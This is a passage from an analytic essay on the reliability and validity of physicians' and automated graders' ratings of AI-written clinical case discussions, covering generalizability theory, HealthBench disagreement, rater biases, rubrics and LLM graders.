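The generalizability coefficient, G, applies when only the ranking of the texts matters. It is 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. The dependability coefficient, Φ, applies when the actual scores matter. It is 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three. Φ is the relevant coefficient when a study takes its physicians' scores from an earlier paper, as Brodeur and colleagues did for most of their experiments, because a change of raters can shift every score. G is enough for the CaBot study because each rater scored both discussions of a case.

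A study of discussants also has to account for differences between cases. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) divides the variance in essay scores into seven parts, for people, tasks, raters and the interactions among them. The same seven parts would apply if several discussants wrote up the same cases and the same physicians scored every write-up. The percentages here are invented.

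| Source of variation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discussant | 20% | One discussant is better across all cases |
| Case | 10% | Everybody writes well about endocarditis |
| Rater | 8% | One physician is harsh |
| Discussant and case | 25% | A discussant is good on hearts and poor on skin |
| Discussant and rater | 5% | One physician likes a particular discussant's style |
| Case and rater | 7% | A cardiologist is strict about heart cases |
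| All three, plus chance | 25% | A physician was tired when reading one discussion |

Only the first row is what the researchers want to measure. The rows for case, rater, and case and rater affect all the discussants equally, so they don't change the ranking. With c cases and r raters:

G = 20 ÷ (20 + 25 ÷ c + 5 ÷ r + 25 ÷ (c × r))

One physician scoring one case gives a G of 0.27. Five scores raise G to 0.39 if five physicians score the same case, to 0.57 if one physician scores five cases, and to 0.65 if a different physician scores each of the five cases. More raters can't make up for having only one case, because a discussant's performance on that case may be unusual.

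Real discussants probably vary a lot between cases. Elstein and colleagues reported in 1978 that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next, a finding that Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) call foundational in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Exam designers already allow for this variation. *Validity of a new assessment rubric for a short-answer test*, a study of a Canadian certification test of clinical reasoning, treats raters, cases and individual questions as separate sources of error.

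Only more physicians, not more cases, would reduce the error that comes from physicians' personal preferences. Some of the physicians in the CaBot study may have liked CaBot's style in general, which belongs in the row for discussant and rater. If physicians' preferences for or against CaBot had a standard deviation of half a point, the average preference of four physicians would typically be off by a quarter of a point (0.5 ÷ √4), whether they read 22 pairs of discussions or 2,000.

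Generalizability theory can't detect an error that all raters share. If every physician gave long discussions an extra point, the analysis would treat the effect of length as a real difference between texts, and reliability would go up. Kishore built a bias like this into simulated scores from language models, and it didn't show in the reliability figures.

### Disputes in HealthBench

HealthBench, an OpenAI test, uses a language model to grade answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. To check that grader, physicians also judged whether answers met some of these criteria, and their judgements are public. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged on one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of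 cases.

Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The researchers interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise from physicians reacting differently to a particular case and from the same physician reacting differently on different days.

The remaining 81.8% of the variation can't all be noise, because the model has no term for the response being judged. Suppose two AI discussions of the endocarditis case are judged on the criterion "recommends blood cultures before further antibiotics". One recommends them and the other doesn't, and all the physicians judge both correctly. The analysis would still put the difference between the two sets of judgements in the 81.8%, even though the physicians agree, since neither the physician nor the criterion explains it.

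The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas put that rate at 0.220, so the variance within cases is about 0.110 of a total of 0.181. Subtracting the variance due to differences in physicians' leniency (0.004) leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases, or 58% of the total. The other 23% or so must be differences between responses that physicians agree on.

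| Source of variation | Original analysis | With responses separated |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Agreed differences between responses | Part of the 81.8% | About 23% |
| Disagreement over particular cases | Part of the 81.8% | About 58% |

Disagreement is still the largest part by a wide margin, so the main conclusion survives, but the original figure overstates it considerably.

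The correction also clears up a confusing comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas describe MedHELM's figure of 0.43 as "substantially higher than our 2.4%", but the two numbers measure different things. MedHELM's 0.43 is a reliability, so higher is better. The 2.4% measures how much the physicians differ in leniency, so lower is better. A fairer match is the reliability of one physician judging different responses on the same criterion:

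23 ÷ (23 + 58 + 2.4) = 0.28

That is almost the same as the 0.27 for one MedHELM clinician. The closeness is partly luck, because one study used yes-or-no judgements and the other five-point ratings. Both results suggest that one physician's opinion of one AI answer is not very reliable.

Because differences in leniency explain so little of the disagreement, training physicians to be equally strict, or dropping the harshest, would barely reduce it. Removing the judgements of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The physicians' specialties also explained very little, although the researchers had to infer these from the cases each physician had judged.

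No physician judged the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate lasting differences of opinion from ones that might disappear on a second reading. Research on breast biopsies suggests the second kind could be important. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, pathologists who looked again at a biopsy with atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. The CaBot researchers could measure this consistency with little effort by giving each physician a few of the same discussions again a month later.

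Missing information was one of the few factors clearly associated with more disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the type of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information raised the odds of a dispute between physicians about 2.6 times, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. In another comparison, physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough. The researchers do not describe adjusting for the criteria in either comparison. Some of the gap may therefore exist because conversations with missing information were judged on criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the response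 asked for the right details.

The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing information would not resolve most disputes. Providing it is still an easy improvement for anyone rating case discussions. Physicians who have only the discussion must guess whether the woman's murmur was new and whether she had already taken antibiotics, and they may guess differently. With the full case presentation, they can check both facts.

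## Whether the ratings measure good reasoning

Physicians can agree about a score because they share a bias. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, describes research on American malpractice claims in which pairs of reviewers independently judged whether an anaesthetist's care was appropriate. Their agreement was fair to good when the patient had a permanent injury, but only slight when the injury was temporary. The higher agreement may have come from a shared bias rather than from easier cases. Reviewers tend to find fault with care after lasting harm, so two of them could reach the same verdict without either assessing the care well.

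*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed about staff, but their scores were too lenient and too similar across different skills. Raters of case discussions can also agree on inaccurate scores if they all mistake fluent prose for good argument.

### Validity as an argument

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* says that validity evidence does not "travel" with a scale to new groups and purposes, so it is a mistake to treat validity as something a scale either has or lacks, as people often do. For example, R-IDEA's reliability on trainees' notes doesn't establish what a score of 10 means for o1-preview's answers.

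The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished five kinds of validity evidence. For a justification score from 1 to 5, they answer these questions:

- Content: do the scoring instructions cover everything a good justification needs, including the case against each alternative?
- Response process: do raters weigh the argument, or do they skim it and score the style?
- Internal structure: do raters agree, and do the items relate to one another as expected?
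- Relations to other variables: do discussants with high scores also do well on other tests of reasoning?
- Consequences: what happens when teachers or hospitals act on the scores?

Michael Kane's framework helps researchers decide which evidence they need most. As *Validation of educational assessments* explains, it traces a score through four inferences, from the original performance to a decision. Any of the four could be unjustified.

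Buckley and colleagues write that CaBot's reasoning "was shown to surpass on several quality dimensions" that of the physicians chosen to present at Massachusetts General Hospital. That claim depends on most of this chain. Their result is much narrower, since it shows only that raters scored CaBot's texts higher.

| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence from the CaBot study |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A discussion that gets a 4 for justification has a better argument than one that gets a 3 | Partial: raters read unlabelled texts in random order, but the methods don't define the scores |
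| Generalisation | Other physicians and other cases would give the same result | Weak: 22 pairs, very few raters, and only four cases with two ratings |
| Extrapolation | The author of the better-rated text reasons better about real patients | Almost none: the test on undiagnosed patients scored diagnoses, not arguments |
| Implications | Doctors who rely on the better-rated author make better decisions | None |

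The claim rests on four inferences and fails if any of them fails. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 41%. Recruiting more raters would mainly strengthen the generalisation inference. The extrapolation inference is especially doubtful for an AI system, because its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Evidence for the last inference is often missing in other fields too. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* tested a checklist for preparing a surgical robot. The researchers concluded that the scores were good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

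### One good impression

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression, or opinion of one quality, influences the scores for other qualities. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner who lets a student's communication affect the marks for other skills. A physician who enjoys the opening of the endocarditis discussion might give it a 5 for engagement, then a 5 for citations without opening any of the cited sources.

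CaBot's lead on all four qualities could reflect either a halo effect or a real advantage on all four. Correlations between items are ambiguous for the same reason. *Examining the nature of feedback within the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX)* analysed 1,427 forms on which assessors had scored medical students in seven areas of clinical work. The seven scores were correlated, which suggests that assessors did not judge each area independently, but a student who takes a good history may also be good at examining patients.

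*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* compared scores from the same rater with scores from different raters in multiple mini-interviews, a series of short interviews often used to select medical students. Two raters each scored their first impression of a candidate and the candidate's performance. The two scores correlated at 0.28 and 0.34 when the same rater gave both, but at 0.21 when different raters gave them. About a third of the same-rater correlation therefore depended on one person giving both scores. Some of that third may be legitimate, since a rater who notices something the other misses may reasonably let it affect both scores.

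Detailed instructions don't always prevent lenient marking. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) examined the marks of 399 medical students. Even with a detailed marking schedule, supervisors marked their own students' projects about half a grade higher than second markers did.

A stronger remedy is to have different physicians score different items. With one physician per item, the 44 texts in the CaBot study would need 176 readings instead of 44. The engagement score could then no longer directly raise the justification score, but a physician who scored only the justification could still be swayed by the writing.

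### Length, fluency and confidence

A longer discussion can earn a higher score fairly because it contains more good arguments, but it can also earn one unfairly just by looking more thorough. Length raises some accuracy scores and can also make human raters think more effort went into the answer. A tired reader is also less likely to check every claim.

Clinicians in *MedArena* (2026) compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for those they rejected. But length no longer predicted their choices once the analysis accounted for the model and the formatting, although bold text and lists still did. Adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the models, so these preferences probably had little effect on the overall result.

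*CLR-voyance* (2026) reports a much stronger association between length and preference. When raters picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 98.7% of the time for spine cases and 77.9% of the time for obesity cases. The researchers' model tended to give more exhaustive answers than the other models, so the raters may have preferred its content rather than its length. In the obesity comparisons with GPT-5, the longer answer won only 37% of the time. The spine raters typically spent 13 to 18 seconds on a case, long enough to read perhaps 50 to 70 words, so they can hardly have weighed the arguments.

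Even in a blinded study, a large lead in ratings can reflect more than medical quality. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes and glucose monitoring. They gave the AI's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and other clinicians' answers 3.58. The two sets of answers differed markedly in length, which may have affected the ratings. The scores also averaged six qualities, from accuracy to empathy, and a rater's impression of one could easily have influenced their scores for the others (a halo effect).

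Researchers can try to correct for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose with length, and the researchers used the slope to adjust the scores of ten models. In its simplest form, the correction is:

adjusted score = score − slope × (length − reference length)

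If each extra 100 words raised a justification score by 0.1 points, correcting for length would take 0.4 points off the lead of a discussion 400 words longer than the one it was compared with. But this correction can be too large, because a model asked for more detail adds arguments as well as words. As acknowledged in the study, its slope combines the effects of added length and added arguments.

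### Changing one thing at a time

A better test is to alter a discussion in only one respect and see which scores change. This example uses one passage from a discussion of the 61-year-old woman with relapsing fever:

| Version | Passage | Expected change in the justification score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Pneumonia is less likely, because it would not cause a new murmur and her fever came back after antibiotics." | |
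| Padded | "Pneumonia always deserves careful thought in a patient with fever and a cough. In this patient, however, it is less likely, because it would not cause a new murmur and her fever came back after antibiotics." | None |
| More confident | "Pneumonia is out of the question, because it would not cause a new murmur and her fever came back after antibiotics." | None, or a fall, because the findings don't justify such certainty |
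| Missing reason | "Pneumonia is less likely, because her fever came back after antibiotics." | A fall |
| False reason | "Pneumonia is less likely, because it would not cause a cough and her fever came back after antibiotics." | A larger fall |

Each physician should read only one version of a case, or they will notice what has changed. The researchers would also need to make similar changes throughout the discussion, since one altered sentence in several pages might not affect the score. If padding the discussion raised the score as much as removing reasons lowered it, the raters would be rewarding length about as much as argument.

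The same method can detect a halo effect. Researchers could make the opening more vivid without changing any of the arguments. The engagement score might reasonably go up, but any rise in the justification score would be a halo effect.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) used padded and shortened answers to test language models that grade text. Three of the models tended to prefer padded answers, but they correctly rated a shortened answer as worse 88% to 100% of the time. So they were responding to both length and content, which a simple comparison of long and short answers would not have shown. Researchers could give physicians the same test.

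*Confidence without consensus?* used a similar approach with physicians. Eight urologists read four abstracts for each of 15 urology studies, one written by people and three by AI models. The four abstracts reported the same findings in different words. But every urologist read all 60, so they could compare the versions of a study.

### Knowing how the case ended

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result when the result gives no further information about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions, including the probabilities known at the time. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey suggest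 that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, so those arguments seem stronger even to someone trying to ignore the result.

Physicians have the same bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change increased it by 28 points.

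Patient outcomes also affect ratings of diagnostic reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors, mostly family doctors, to score trainees in six written cases. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a pulmonary embolism. The patient recovered in one version and got worse from an undiagnosed clot in the other. Across all six cases, trainees averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one (the Dutch pass mark is 6). About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process, so they presumably thought they were judging the reasoning. Since the trainee made the same oversight in both versions, the supervisors may have been too lenient after a good outcome, too harsh after a bad one, or both.

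Physicians also find more faults in reasoning when they know it led to the wrong diagnosis. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to identify cognitive biases in written cases. The physicians identified an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one.

Outcome bias may have less effect on ratings of very good care. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three cases but not in the fourth, where the care had been excellent. One case isn't enough to show that excellent reasoning protects against this bias.

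In a case discussion, this bias would make the justification score partly a measure of diagnostic accuracy. A rater who already knows that the patient has endocarditis may find the argument from the murmur more convincing than it is. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can be useful evidence when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. That rarely applies here, because the rater can read the same case presentation as the discussant.

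Warning raters about the bias has not worked, according to van Sassen and colleagues. Researchers should instead withhold the final diagnosis until the raters have submitted their scores, and ask whether they recognised the case. Buckley and colleagues don't report whether their raters knew the final diagnoses, which were already in print.

### When the argument needs a specialist

The CaBot raters were all internists, who might miss an error that a specialist would catch. Suppose a discussant calls the dark lines under the woman's nails strong evidence of endocarditis. The claim sounds plausible, and a rater might give the justification a 5. But a specialist in infectious disease would be more likely to object that such lines often come from minor injuries. The raters may also miss a rare disease that the discussant should have considered.

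*The Teamwork Assessment Scale* offers some indirect evidence that a rater's expertise matters. Physicians and students rated the teamwork of medical students in simulated ward rounds. The physicians' scores correlated at 0.64 with the teams' clinical performance, while the students' scores correlated at 0.04. The physicians also agreed with one another much more closely than the students did. But students and physicians differ in knowledge much more than internists and cardiologists do.

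In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, a sports scientist rated AI versions of medical reports higher than human ones, while a geriatrician's ratings showed no significant difference. With only one rater from each background, the disagreement could just reflect personal taste.

Ideally, a specialist would check the medical claims in each discussion and look for missing diagnoses, while a generalist would judge whether the argument was easy to follow. If generalists preferred CaBot and specialists didn't, its lead would probably come more from clear writing than from medical judgement.

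### Believing that an AI wrote it

The CaBot raters usually guessed the author of a discussion wrongly, and those guesses could have affected their scores. Labels had such an effect on the general public in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, where people read the same advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. They rated the "human" advice as more reliable and more empathic than the "AI" advice, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

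Labels can also affect how people judge arguments. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that people were more likely to be fooled by logical fallacies when they were labelled as human-written. The participants were not physicians, who may do better on medical arguments because they can check them against their own knowledge.

There is some evidence from clinicians, but it is harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians were about as accurate as chance at guessing the source of psychological advice, and they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Since the researchers measured these beliefs instead of assigning them, the clinicians may have liked the advice first and then guessed that an expert wrote it, as may also have happened in the CaBot study.

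To test the effect of beliefs about authorship alone, researchers could tell half of the physicians that an AI wrote the endocarditis discussion and the other half that a colleague did, then reveal the truth. If each physician read one discussion, researchers would need about 215 physicians per group to reliably detect an effect as large as the one among the public. They would need fewer if each physician read several.

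### What experts can see

Despite these biases, expert judgement has a large advantage over a fixed answer key because experts can recognise a good argument nobody expected. Suppose a discussant argues that the woman's fever favours endocarditis because it went away during a week of antibiotics and then returned, and a short course can suppress an infected valve without curing it. The discussant would get no credit for this under an answer key that listed only the murmur, the nails and the urine, but a physician could see at once that it was a good point.

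Experts are also the main audience for a conference, so it makes sense to ask them whether a discussion gave them the instructive analysis that Castleman wanted. Their ratings are fairly direct evidence of how well a discussion works for physicians, but much less direct evidence of how well its author reasons.

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always make it more reliable. The physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' study had a list of biases to look for, but their agreement on whether each bias was present was close to zero (0.000 to 0.044). *It does not have to be either or!* treats itemised scoring and overall judgement as two ends of a continuum. Raters could combine them by giving an overall score and writing down the arguments that most influenced it. Another physician could then check whether those arguments were sound.

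### Scores or choices

Instead of scoring each discussion, physicians can read two and choose the better one. This removes differences in harshness, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. Researchers often turn these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each author a strength, s:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

An author whose strength is 1 higher than a rival's should win about 73% of the time, but the ranking doesn't show whether either author is any good. If two discussions of the endocarditis case both recommend more antibiotics before taking blood cultures, one of them still wins, though both could get low absolute scores.

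In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked more than 736 clinicians to choose between AI answers without knowing which models had written them, and to score the answers from −2 to 2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

Their data on individual choices support a milder conclusion. In 5,168 comparisons, clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as less harmless (4.0%) or less accurate (2.1%) than the other. In 46.0% of comparisons, the preferred answer was not rated more harmless than the other, but nearly all of these were ties. Both answers in a tie may have been safe, so the clinician could reasonably choose the clearer one. The model rankings are harder to interpret because the models did not all answer the same questions.

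Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, using pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than chance. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, scored 0.588. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups must overlap heavily in what they predict. A halo effect could explain some of this overlap, since the same clinician made the choice and gave all the ratings. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a dangerous drug interaction makes an answer unsafe.

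The two methods work best together. A physician could choose the better of two discussions, then say whether each one is good enough to teach from and whether it contains a dangerous error.

### From ratings to better decisions

The most direct test of whether better-rated discussions lead to better decisions would use physicians who did not know the diagnosis. Each would read a case, write a plan, read a discussion and then revise the plan. Some discussions would have high justification scores and others low ones, and some in each group would reach the wrong diagnosis.

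It is essential to include discussions that reach the wrong diagnosis. A persuasive argument for pulmonary embolism could lead a physician to give blood thinners to a woman with endocarditis, which might increase her risk of bleeding in the brain. If highly rated discussions improved plans when they were right but did more damage when they were wrong, the ratings would be measuring persuasiveness as well as good reasoning.

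Buckley and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that doctors may benefit more from seeing a colleague's reasoning than from seeing only the diagnosis. They say future studies will need to test how physicians work with AI and when an AI second opinion would be useful in patient care.

Showing an effect on patients' health would be much harder. Cooper's report describes a trial of pulse oximeters, which monitor blood oxygen, in 20,802 surgical patients. The monitors helped staff detect more cases of low oxygen, but the trial found no difference in complications after surgery. Only 0.15% of patients had heart attacks, so reliably detecting a 25% reduction would have required about 500,000 patients. A case discussion affects care less directly than a monitor does, so a trial of case discussions would do better to measure something more common, such as how long patients wait for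 the correct diagnosis.

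## Itemised rubrics and automated graders

A physician who scores a justification from 1 to 5 has to decide what a 4 requires, and a fluent style or knowledge of the outcome can influence that decision. With an itemised rubric, physicians make most of that decision in advance by writing specific criteria for one case, such as "recommends blood cultures before any more antibiotics". A rater then marks each criterion as met or not met. The rater can be a person or a language model, which is called an automated grader.

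Itemised rubrics depend on precise wording. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which vague criteria led raters to interpret a rubric inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression. A criterion such as "justifies the diagnosis well" would have the same problems as the 1-to-5 scale.

### Scoring one answer

The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one conversation, in which an emergency physician asks about new guidance on treating cardiac arrest.

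Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, as Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rubrics Fail*. The score for one answer is:

score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a model gives this answer about the 61-year-old woman with relapsing fever:

"Infective endocarditis is most likely, given her relapsing fever and new murmur. Pneumonia would not explain the murmur. She should have three sets of blood cultures before any more antibiotics, then start treatment that includes gentamicin at 3 mg per kilogram a day. She should also have an echocardiogram and a whole-body scan."

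An invented rubric for the case might score it like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names infective endocarditis as the most likely diagnosis | 10 | Yes |
| Recommends several blood cultures before any more antibiotics | 8 | Yes |
| Recommends an echocardiogram | 7 | Yes |
| Explains why pneumonia is less likely | 5 | Yes |
| Warns that earlier antibiotics could make the cultures falsely negative | 5 | No |
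| Asks about recent dental treatment | 5 | No |
| Orders a whole-body scan without giving a reason | −4 | Yes |
| Recommends treating her only for pneumonia | −10 | No |

The answer earns 30 of a possible 40 points and loses 4, so it scores 26 ÷ 40 = 65%. Unlike the additive checklist for the Grey Matters cases, this rubric can penalise an unnecessary test. But it covers only tests that somebody listed in advance, such as the whole-body scan, so an unnecessary bone marrow biopsy would have lost no points.

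About 86% of the criteria attached to HealthBench conversations are specific to one question. The rest come from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations.

OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks that physicians might bring to a chatbot, such as working through a differential diagnosis or drafting a note. It has about two criteria per task, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so missing one criterion can lower the task's score substantially.

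GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 out of 100, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the tasks came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, so easy questions don't explain the lead. A bigger concern is that OpenAI grades this test with GPT-5.4 itself. Specific criteria leave less room for favouritism than a broad rating would, but a grader from another company would have been more convincing.

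HealthBench Professional also corrects for length by taking off about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). After this correction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8, both with extended reasoning switched off.

### What a low percentage means

Good doctors can score badly on a long rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese test of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them. The answers met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. Eleven AI models met 40% to 52%, although GPT-5.1 marked their answers. The physicians probably left out much that they considered obvious, as the discussants in published conferences do.

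ClinConsensus gives every criterion equal weight, so a discussant who forgot the blood cultures would lose no more than one who forgot a point about communication. Zheng and colleagues argue that an average also rewards scattered hits in answers that miss the main decisions. They replaced it with a score that gives no credit below 10 criteria, roughly the physicians' average, and partial credit from there up:

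credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

Under the new score, a system that meets 10 criteria in each of two cases gets 4.8%, while one that meets 20 in one case and none in the other gets 26.2%, although both average 33%. The new score gives more credit for a thorough answer, but it also ranks a system that failed one case completely above one that partly met the criteria in both.

Weighting the criteria is a more direct way to show which ones matter most. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested three models on five difficult cases with 184 criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). In one case, a blood marker of heart strain had nearly halved since admission. All three models kept to the admission diagnosis of heart failure and failed to use the drop as evidence that the patient no longer had too much fluid. A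 physician reading a fluent plan could easily overlook that omission, but it will lower the score if the rubric has a criterion for it.

The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority. However, only 10 criteria were trivial, and the models did about as badly on moderately important criteria as on critical ones. The models missed many critical criteria, but the results are weak evidence that importance itself made a criterion harder to meet.

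### Checking graders against physicians

Grading 5,000 conversations by hand would take physicians far too long, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common label. Random marking scores about 0.5. Ismail and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and beat the average physician in five of seven themes. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller Google model. It scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against one another.

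The check covers only the consensus criteria. Nobody compared the grader with physicians on the question-specific criteria, which make up most of the test. These criteria are probably easier to mark. When Farrow and colleagues gave the same answers to three model graders, any two graders agreed on 88% to 91% of the question-specific criteria but only 71% to 82% of the consensus ones.

Changing the grader also changes the scores. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on specific criteria and stricter on consensus criteria, so adding or subtracting a constant would not make their scores comparable.

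CPC-Bench uses an automated judge to decide whether a model's diagnosis matches the confirmed one, and Buckley and colleagues found it 86% accurate against physicians' verdicts. Errors at that rate can hide real differences between systems. If the judge is equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect diagnoses, two systems that are right in 60% and 70% of cases will appear to be right in about 57% and 64%.

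Ismail and colleagues report higher agreement, with three graders matching the expert's verdict on 92.8% to 94.6% of criteria. A grader that marked everything "not met" would have matched 62%. The experts' verdicts were not independent of the graders, because whenever at least two graders disagreed with the expert on a criterion, the researchers asked the expert to reconsider it. Any changed verdict raised the agreement.

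### Scoring trainees' reasoning

Grading is harder when the rater has to judge degrees of quality. Schaye and colleagues trained small language models to score residents' admission notes on parts of R-IDEA. They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that, given a random note that deserves a label and a random note that doesn't, the model ranks the first higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

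| What the model had to identify in New York | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Differentials that deserved 0 | 0.87 |
| Differentials that deserved 2 | 0.89 |
| Explanations that deserved full marks | 0.85 |
| Differentials that deserved 1, and explanations that deserved 0 or 1 | 0.57 to 0.80 |

The models could identify the highest and lowest scores on the differential diagnosis scale, but the team judged the results in the last row too weak to use. In Cincinnati, the AUROC for identifying fully explained reasoning was only 0.75, and a program that counted diseases and looked for ranking words did best on the differential.

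The team also merged R-IDEA's separate scores for explaining the leading diagnosis and explaining the alternatives, because the models available then had difficulty distinguishing the two explanations. The merged score hides trainees' weakness in explaining the alternatives. With today's much larger models, the merger would probably be unnecessary.

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, studied a shorter task. Medical students had written 122 one- or two-sentence summaries of virtual patients, and two experts had agreed on scores for them. Four models scored each summary five times on six items. Two were yes-or-no, such as whether the facts were right. The other four used three levels to rate qualities such as how well the student turned raw findings into medical concepts.

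With the simplest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave virtually the same scores in all five runs, but only 59% of its scores matched the experts'. Adding three worked examples with reasons raised the match to 71%. Mistral Large had the highest match of any model, at 77%. Repeated runs therefore test a grader's consistency but not its accuracy, since it can make the same mistake every time.

The models generally matched the experts better on the yes-or-no items than on the three-level ones. This supports splitting a judgement into simple questions, though chance agreement is also more likely with two options than with three. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on the three-level items.

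A grader could agree perfectly with physicians and still be wrong. A physician and a model that both followed R-IDEA could each give 10 out of 10 to the assessment that wrongly blamed a lung clot for the blood in the woman's urine. A model trained on physicians' scores can also learn their preference for fluent writing. To test whether a grader is right, researchers need texts whose errors they already know.

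### Planting one error

Researchers can create such texts by inserting the errors themselves. For example, they could change the gentamicin dose in the invented answer from 3 to 30 mg per kilogram. Giving the woman that dose could destroy her kidneys or hearing, but the answer would still score 65% because none of the eight criteria covers the dose.

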